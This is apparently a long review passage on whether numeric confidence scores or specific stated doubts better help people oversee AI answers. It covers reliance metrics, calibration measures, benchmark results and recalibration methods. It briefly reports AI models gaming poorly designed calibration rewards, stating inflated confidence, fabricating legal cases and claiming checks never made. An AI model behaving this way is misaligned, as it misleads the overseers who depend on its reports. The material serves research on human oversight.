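# Specific stated doubts versus numeric confidence scores in AI-assisted human decisions

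## The two kinds of warning and how decisions are scored

When an AI system summarises a report, answers a medical question or reads a contract, a person, called the overseer, has to decide whether to accept the answer, check it, change it or reject it. AI systems often write their mistakes as fluently as everything else, so many designers attach a warning. One common warning is a confidence score, a single number for how likely the whole answer is to be right. The alternative is a specific doubt, a statement that a particular claim is uncertain or unchecked, with or without the reason.

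Take an analyst who wants a summary of a company's annual reports before deciding on a loan. The system returns a page covering revenue, debts, a pending lawsuit and the number of staff. Underneath stands one of these two lines:

- "82% confident."
- "I could not open the 2024 filing, so the revenue figure is unchecked."

The percentage covers the whole page and doesn't show which claim to check first. An analyst who takes it seriously can trust the page, check all of it or discard it. With the sentence about the filing, the analyst can open the document and compare one number in five minutes. But the sentence doesn't give the probability that the revenue figure is wrong, and the analyst has to guess whether the lack of a warning about the debts and the lawsuit means those claims are reliable.

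### What differs between the two lines

The two lines differ in scope (a warning can cover a whole answer, one step of reasoning or a single word) and in form (it can be a number, a colour or a sentence). They also differ in whether the analyst learns what the system left unchecked, and why. If analysts made better loan decisions with the sentence about the filing, nobody could tell which of these differences had helped.

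A warning's scope, its use of numbers or words, and whether it gives a reason can vary independently. "82% for the summary, 55% for the revenue figure" is still numeric but scores one figure separately. "I am fairly sure of this summary" expresses confidence in the whole summary in words. "82% confident; one filing would not open" adds a reason but doesn't identify the claim it affects.

Experiments seldom separate them this cleanly, partly because the techniques make it hard. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people saw the same AI-written answers to medical questions, either with no warning or with uncertainty shown at one of three levels. For the whole answer, people saw a bar with the model's self-reported percentage. For the reasoning steps, they saw a diagram of linked arguments for and against the main claim, each with its own percentage. For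 single words, they saw red shading, darker where the model had assigned the word a lower probability while writing. The origin of the number and the look of the display therefore changed along with the scope. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that each level calls for its own method and that one uniform display would have put some of them at a disadvantage. That is reasonable for a test of three realistic products, but the study is a weak basis for conclusions about scope alone. None of the displays listed sources that the model had failed to consult, so the study has little bearing on a sentence like the one about the filing.

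### Doubted, unchecked and false claims

A system doubts a claim when it gives the claim a low probability. A claim is unverified when the system did not check it against a source, test or record. A claim is false when it does not match the facts. These properties often occur together, but they can also occur separately, as in the loan summary.

- **Doubted, yet true.** The system opens a scanned balance sheet, finds a smudged digit in the debt figure, reads it as a 3 and rates that reading at 60%. The digit is a 3.
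- **Unchecked, yet true and not doubted.** The 2024 filing will not open, so the system gives a revenue figure it retains from its training data and rates it at 97%. The figure is correct.
- **False, yet checked and not doubted.** The system opens the right filing, copies the number of staff from the previous year's column and rates it at 97%.

The wrong staff number is the dangerous error because neither warning would catch it. A score based on the system's own doubt stays high, and even an honest list of skipped checks omits the number. Errors with no sign of doubt also occur in real cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that a language model had made up, and notes that models often present such fabrications as confidently as facts.

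A warning can point to the right claim and still mislead about what it measures. A warning that a revenue figure is unchecked is a reason to look at the filing, but only weak evidence that the figure is wrong. A score can be poorly calibrated, with far fewer than 82% of the answers marked "82%" being right. A system can also overclaim by reporting a check that, according to its own record, it never made.

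### The usual experiment

Most experiments on such warnings borrow their design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides, but with an AI system as the advisor. A participant reads a question, sees the AI's answer with or without a warning, may get a chance to check it, and gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answers and usually prepare the AI's answers beforehand, so they can set how often the AI is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues used eight questions, and the AI was right on four. Before choosing yes or no, participants could follow links in the answer or search the web in a side panel, and the software logged the links they followed and the searches they made.

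In a two-step study, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI followed its advice or already held that view, which a one-step study can't show. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI advice and found this sequence in 20 of them.

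Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran the two-step version with 400 people. The tasks were answering logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and guessing the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. To measure reliance, they kept only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. They also wanted people to engage with the problem before seeing any advice, because one-step studies can produce artificially high overreliance. The loan analyst, however, doesn't write a summary before reading the AI's, so the one-step design is more realistic for that kind of work, though its results are harder to interpret.

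### What researchers count

*Agreement* is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and *accuracy* is the share that are right. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI output that is right. *Checking behaviour* is whether people open a source, run a search, or do neither before they decide. These measures all describe actions, which a trust questionnaire doesn't capture, since a person can distrust a system and still accept its answer to save time.

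A warning can change how often people check an AI's answer without changing how often they agree with it, so a study that records only agreement can miss the effect. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed uncertainty for each reasoning step, people clicked on links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% when there was no warning. People agreed with the AI about as often with or without the warning, and their accuracy did not differ reliably.

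The two reliance errors need more care, because papers count them differently. By the older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, every accepted wrong answer is overreliance, even if the person had begun with the same wrong answer. A newer convention counts only people who began with the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. Bo and colleagues use two rates, both restricted to cases of initial disagreement:

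- reliance on good advice = good advice followed ÷ (good advice followed + good advice refused)
- self-reliance = bad advice refused ÷ (bad advice refused + bad advice followed)

Dividing the first rate by one minus the second compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often, so their choices show no ability to tell good advice from bad. A ratio above 1 means they follow good advice more often.

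The base of each percentage matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports two percentages with different bases: teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. These results also show that underreliance can be the larger problem, which a study tracking only overreliance could not detect.

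### Why a fall in agreement is not yet a gain

Any warning that makes people accept less AI output will tend to reduce overreliance. A warning so alarming that nobody accepted anything would eliminate overreliance, but also all the benefit of the correct answers. Bo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested a standing disclaimer, coloured highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that argued for an answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. The exception was the plain disclaimer, which improved the ratio between the two on the LSAT questions but not on the jar task.

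For a choice between two options, the trade has a simple form. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that they reject. Then:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If the AI is right 75% of the time, *r* must rise by three percentage points to offset each one-point drop in *a*.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, worked at exactly this rate. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases. In 20.8 points of that total they threw away a correct answer, and in only 9.7 did they catch an error. The study varied how much of the AI's assessment people saw. Its plainest and fullest versions compare as follows, in percentages of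 all decisions:

| | Overall advice only | Separate photo and specification assessments, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Rejected right advice | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Final decision right | 61.8 | 66.9 |

With the fuller display, people accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Their accuracy rose, although they caught a smaller share of the AI's errors (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Across all four versions of the display, the differences in caught errors were small enough to be chance. The higher accuracy does not by itself show that the display improved people's judgement, because someone who accepted every piece of advice unread would have scored 75%, better than any group in the study.

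The same arithmetic affects how far laboratory results generalize. Villavicencio and colleagues made the AI wrong on half the questions, as did Bo and colleagues on the LSAT task. In a two-option task with an AI that is right half the time, a warning that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten points each leaves accuracy unchanged. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same warning lowers accuracy by eight points. The warning may still be worthwhile where one bad loan costs more than several missed good ones, but one can't judge that from accuracy, which counts both errors equally.

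### Better than the person, or better than both

A study can compare AI-assisted people with people working alone, or with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The two comparisons can give different results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from one research team. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which was better than either alone.

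Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. Outperforming the better of the two is often called complementarity. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition, which requires the team's measured loss to be lower than that of either member alone. Teams sometimes achieve this, as in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where people working with a language model scored 0.534 on a stock-ordering task, against 0.484 for the better alternative. However, the "human-only" group in that study also had the output of a conventional planning tool.

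The easier test is still useful where law or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI. But neither test isolates the effect of a warning. If analysts with an AI summary and a confidence score outperform analysts with no AI, the summary may account for all of the improvement. Researchers need a second group that gets the same summary without the score to measure what the score adds, and a third that gets the summary with a specific doubt instead of the score to compare the two kinds of warning.

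Most of this evidence also comes from people who had little chance to learn how reliable the AI's advice was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without being told whether their decisions were correct. Only ten papers included such feedback. Compared with the other papers, their results relative to the better performer (the human or the AI alone) were higher by 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, but no study had deliberately varied feedback. An analyst who sees scores such as "82% confident" every week and later learns which loans failed could come to use them differently from a participant who sees them for twenty minutes.

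## How a confidence score is produced and where calibration fails

A developer who wants to print "82% confident" under a loan summary can get the number from the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words, from how often repeated runs give the same answer, or by asking the model for a percentage. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Word probabilities

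A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.648.

Every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, so long answers tend to score below short ones even when both are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the *T*-th root of the product for an answer of *T* tokens. For a three-token answer with a product of 0.648, the corrected score is the cube root, about 0.87.

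Even after this correction, the number measures how likely the wording is. "Revenue was $4 million" and "The company took in $4 million" are equally true, yet they compete for probability. The method therefore suits short answers from a fixed list, such as multiple-choice options. For these, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all permitted options. For other answers they ask the model a second question, whether its answer is correct, and look at the probabilities of the two possible replies:

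confidence = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

Some providers don't release these probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not get them for OpenAI's GPT-5 (*When Confidence Fails*). Also, if a model writes out its reasoning and names option C there, that mention biases the probability of "C" on the answer line. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

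### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count:

confidence = runs that give the most common answer ÷ all runs

One way to produce a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, which researchers call self-consistency. If seven runs out of ten give the same revenue figure, the score is 70%. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. For free text, someone also has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. A model that repeats one mistake in every run still gets a score of 100%, for example when all ten runs copy the number of staff from the previous year's column.

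### Asking for a percentage

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This "verbalized confidence" works with any product, which is why most recent benchmarks use it. But the model generates the percentage as text, and the result resembles the round numbers that people give. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

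A model's stated percentage can also be far from its word probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on medical questions with the correct option removed. The model stated 97% confidence on average, while its word probabilities for the options it chose averaged 28%.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and compare each band's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

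ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

The *Brier score* works answer by answer. With *p* as the stated confidence, and *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is perfect on both measures. A separate measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is used for discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

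Suppose a system gives ten answers, marks each 80%, and gets eight right. All ten fall in one band, where confidence and accuracy match, so the ECE is 0. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16. But the right and wrong answers all have the same score, so AUROC is 0.5, and an overseer with time to check only two answers can't use the scores to choose which two.

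Suppose another system gives the same ten answers, but marks the eight correct ones 95% and the two wrong ones 20%. Its ECE is worse, at 0.08, because 95% is a little too low for answers that are all correct and 20% is too high for answers that are all wrong. Its Brier score is 0.01 and its AUROC is 1. The overseer checks the two low-scoring answers and finds both errors.

Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favour the less useful system. ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bands, and a system can push it towards zero by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score doesn't reward this in the same way, because a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. But the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure, and it also depends on how hard the questions are. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size,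 so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures how well scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC because stated percentages are often on the wrong scale but can still put answers in a useful order. Which property an overseer needs depends on the decision. An overseer picking which five of fifty summaries to check needs discrimination, but calibration is necessary for deciding whether one summary is safe enough to act on.

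### Which method separates right from wrong answers

Del and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement in three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tested a simple average of the two. The table gives the AUROC in each subject area.

| | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated percentage, averaged over eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
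| Agreement among eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both methods, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining both methods over two runs did better than either method alone over eight. Results also varied by subject. On law questions, a single stated percentage had an AUROC of only 0.574, and the combined method with eight runs reached 0.681. These are multiple-choice exam questions, so the results are weak evidence about reading contracts, but they give no reason to expect better performance there.

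Confidence measures can rank differently in very small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, Google's open four-billion-parameter model, on trivia. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of cases, and its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure built from word probabilities. The paper also reports 0.999 for self-consistency over ten runs, but that figure comes from counting how many of the ten answers were correct. A deployed system has no answer key, so it can count only how many answers agree.

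### One number for a long answer

These tests score one short answer at a time. A loan summary contains many claims, so a single percentage for all of them can mean several things.

Suppose a page makes twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be right. The probability that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and on average one claim is wrong. The system could accurately report a confidence score of either 36%, the chance that the page has no errors, or 95%, the expected share of correct claims. If the claims are not independent, the chance of an error-free page can be different. It could be as high as 95% if all twenty claims come from one table that the system either read correctly or misread.

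The same problem affects the "82% confident" under the loan summary. If the summary makes twenty independent claims, 82% could be the chance that all of them are right, which would make each claim about 99% likely to be right. It could instead be the chance that each claim is right, in which case the page has about a 2% chance of being error-free and the analyst should expect three or four errors. Or it could refer only to the main conclusion, such as whether the company can repay.

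The ambiguity also makes such scores hard to test. To compute ECE for summaries, researchers must decide whether a page with one wrong figure counts as right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call defining both confidence and correctness for open-ended text an unsolved problem. Scoring each claim separately avoids part of this problem, and a later section covers the methods. Most calibration results, including those below, come from short answers that researchers can mark right or wrong.

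### Benchmarks and the effect of difficulty

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model got every question three times and had to give an answer and a probability. A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, and recalling particular words from well-known books. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

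Five models had Brier scores higher, and therefore worse, than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. This doesn't prove that their confidence scores are worse than useless. A model that gets 70% of the questions right and always states 70% is just as well calibrated as the guesser, but its Brier score is 0.21. Comparisons between models of similar accuracy are safer.

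Question difficulty has a large effect on calibration. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. One set, LifeEval, was designed to vary only difficulty. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model has to guess the age of death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The real probability comes from US life tables.

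For the one-year window, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For the twenty-year window, their average was 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A simple explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. Reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

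The gap can be far wider on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them. The researchers excluded problems that others had already solved or that were not clearly stated, leaving 87 attempts. The mean forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved nine (10.3%), with proofs that a computer checked.

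The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every problem, and the ECE was 0.513. But the ratings ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the 61 problems it rated below 70% and six of the 26 it rated 70% or higher. A mathematician would get some benefit from using the percentages to choose where to start, but would waste a great deal of time by taking them literally.

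Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, because a list of the problems that a model rates most promising will contain many that it rated too highly. The AUROC also rests on only nine successes, and a single argument settled several of them. The model made its forecasts before working on the problems, so they don't measure how reliable its confidence is once it has an answer.

### When information is missing

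Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested what happens to a well-calibrated score when the right answer is unavailable. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5's mean stated confidence of 80.9% was close to its accuracy of 82.8%. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with a statement that the information was insufficient to determine the answer.

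GPT-5 chose this option in only 19.2% of cases. Its mean confidence fell 12 points to 69%, while its accuracy fell 64 points. GPT-4o chose the option more often, in 38.2% of cases, but its mean confidence was 86%. A confidence score that had been trustworthy on ordinary questions was little help in detecting that the conditions had changed.

The test has a weakness, though. The questions still contained every clinical detail, and only the correct option was missing. A model that worked out the diagnosis but didn't find it in the list could reasonably reject the claim that the information was insufficient. "None of these" would have been a fairer replacement for the correct option.

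In another part of the study, the researchers added warnings that details might be missing, although nothing was. The models' confidence barely changed, which was the right response because their accuracy held steady too. The researchers count it as a failure.

### The newest models

Models from the second half of 2026 don't all err in the same direction. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests them on questions about changes in land use, based on four decades of satellite images. Some questions require calculating from recorded data, and others require reading a map. The table compares mean stated confidence with the share of correct answers.

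| | AUROC | Calculation: stated / right | Map: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 71% / 94.2% | 63% / 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% / 95.9% | 62% / 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 88% / 94.9% | 82% / 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% / 91.8% | 91% / 66.1% |

The two Claude models understated their accuracy by 16 to 25 points, and GPT-6 Astra understated its accuracy by five to seven. Gemini 3 Flash, the oldest of the four, gave confidence scores close to its actual accuracy on calculations but was overconfident by 25 points on maps. An overseer who saw "70%" from Opus 5.5 and "90%" from Gemini 3 Flash on a map question would be wrong to trust Gemini more.

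On other tasks, though, recent OpenAI models were overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether 9,852 texts contained a given type of error. GPT-6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 16 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in the main condition a confidence score between 90 and 100. The scores averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Much as in the worked example, the scores were nearly constant, so they can't show which answers are wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 97 of its 123 answers in that range, with a mean of 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. It scored another 20 in the 80s, and 65% of those were right.

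Models from the same developer can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without a list of candidates. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time with a mean stated confidence of 17.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with a mean of 43%. On questions that combine text and images, however, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports overconfidence in all eight models it tested. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, at 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

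In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as chance, but their stated confidence was 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, with a stated confidence of 67%. The study used only three texts, chosen because the teenager's was the most formal, so it can't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

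An overseer can rarely look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### Why stated confidence is often too high

Many researchers attribute poor calibration to how developers train models. A model first learns to predict the next token in text. If a phrase continues in a certain way 70% of the time, the best probability to assign that continuation is 70%, so this stage encourages calibrated word probabilities. Developers then train the model further by rewarding, for instance, answers that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. Xie and colleagues argue that this stage sharpens the probabilities. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability in each round, until the model assigns it a probability near 100%. *Decoupling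 Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically for training that rewards only correct final answers, and adds that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration.

To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways on the same data. Its average ECE was 0.163 before this training. Training on examples of correct answers lowered ECE to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. A common reward-based method (GRPO) lowered ECE to 0.135, and training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) lowered it to 0.117.

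Training on examples greatly improved calibration, and the other two methods did not make it worse. The researchers attribute the small improvements to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing how the model assigns confidence. Because the starting model had already been through reward-based training, the experiment is stronger evidence that calibration can be repaired than of what damaged it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 provides better evidence of the cause. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, it documented a loss of calibration after training on human feedback.

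Reward-based training can only adjust what a model already produces, so a model that almost never outputs "40%" as its confidence gets almost no feedback on when 40% would have been right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to state a few high values before such training and still do so afterward.

Grading may also worsen calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers may also prefer a confident tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

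Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the mechanism behind overconfidence in two open models with about three billion parameters each. The models first answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers substituted the correct answer before the rating step and changed nothing else. They then studied the cases where the model rated the correct answer lower than its own wrong one. By comparing internal activity in the two versions, they traced the difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting the most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the models' internal tendency to favor high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%.

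A model's internal activity may also contain better information about whether its answers are correct than the percentages it writes. Cacioli trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the percentages the model wrote.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

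If a system's answers marked 98% are right 83% of the time, a developer can relabel them as 83%. A common version of this correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes extreme values more moderate. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tests it with Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The ECE fell from 0.386 to 0.154, but the AUROC stayed at 0.794 because the correction did not change the order of the scores.

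For the same reason, no rule for relabelling scores could separate the right answers from the wrong ones among the ten answers scored 80%. Any such rule would give all ten the same new score.

Altering a model's internals can have the same limitation. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the components they had found, the ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in the other. The second model's Brier score after this adjustment was 0.161. A system that was right a fifth of the time and always stated 20% would have about the same Brier score and an ECE of zero, so the second model's low ECE is not evidence that its adjusted percentages separate right answers from wrong ones. A weaker adjustment gave that model a better Brier score (0.146) but a worse ECE (0.063).

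A correction also holds only for the kind of task it was fitted to. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was slightly over 90% on both calculation and map questions, but it answered 91.8% of the calculation questions correctly and 66.1% of the map questions. Lowering its scores enough to match its accuracy on maps would make it badly underconfident on calculations. The hard-easy effect creates the same problem whenever a system can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

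Better discrimination takes new information or new training. Del and colleagues showed that extra runs supply new information. Cacioli retrained Gemma 3 4B on percentages based on how often it had answered each question correctly in ten tries, and AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. But the retrained model used almost only two values, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Relabelling would be useful here because the two groups differ in accuracy.

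Developers can also reward a model directly for stating accurate percentages, but the reward needs careful design. In principle, a model can earn a good calibration score on a hard question by answering badly and stating a low percentage. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models did game poorly designed rewards, and that they lost accuracy mainly on harder questions.

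All of these repairs depend on answers that someone has already marked. Exam questions come with an answer key, but a bank that wanted to recalibrate the score on its loan summaries would have to check a large number of past summaries claim by claim, decide how to mark a page with one wrong figure, and repeat the work whenever the model or the type of borrower changed.

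## What people do with a confidence score

An analyst who sees "82% confident" under a loan summary has to read the number, compare it with how sure they are of their own view, and then accept the summary, reject it or look for more evidence. Even a well-calibrated score can fail to help at any of these steps. The experiments in this section compare answers with and without a score, label or general hedge, or compare different versions of these signals. None includes a group that sees a specific doubt.

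### Reading the number

People may not know what to do with a percentage. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 photographs showed skin cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw the model's raw percentage, a third saw a percentage corrected for calibration, and a fourth saw the corrected figure as a frequency. For one image, the raw score was 82% and the corrected score was 72%. The fourth group read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

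If people understand a score, they should adopt the AI's answer more often when the score is high. Among participants who had first disagreed with the AI, only the frequency group did this. In both percentage groups, the score had no detectable relation to whether people switched. Correcting the percentages made no clear difference, but the corrections averaged only about eight percentage points.

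Frequencies may be easier to reason with, as earlier psychological research suggests, but the frequency version also told people that the number described the AI's record on similar images. A percentage with the same explanation might have worked just as well. Participants did not rate the frequency version as easier to understand.

No version of the score reduced overreliance. When participants had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they switched to the AI's answer in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each figure rests on only 18 to 24 cases, so the differences could be due to chance. The scores were also little help when the AI was wrong. On one image of a cancer that 86% of participants had identified correctly on their own, the AI answered benign with a raw score of 94%, so paying closer attention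 to the score would have made people less accurate.

Another difficulty is that many language models rarely give low confidence scores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested models on yes-or-no reasoning questions built from Wikipedia's database of facts. GPT-4o's average confidence score was 94%, but only 63% of its answers were right. The figures were 95% and 73% for OpenAI's o1, and 86% and 63% for a small Llama 3.1 model. A score of 85% from such a model is low and a reason for caution, but a reader who takes it at face value will find it reassuring.

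Sun and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people answered these questions, stated how sure they were, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw a model's answer, some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers made people much surer of their own answers but not more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew by 13 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 16 points if they also saw its confidence score.

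### Comparing the score with one's own confidence

An overseer who has already formed a view needs to know how reliable that view is as well. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a borrower will repay, while the AI predicts default with 82% confidence. Assume that both figures are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, and that repayment and default were equally likely at the start. Then:

odds of default = (0.82 ÷ 0.18) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 1.95

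The probability of default is therefore about 66%, so the analyst should switch to the AI's prediction, though with less confidence than the AI's score. Now suppose the analyst is underconfident, and predictions they feel 70% sure of are right 85% of the time. With the same AI score, the odds of default fall to 0.80, a probability of about 45%, so the analyst should keep the original prediction.

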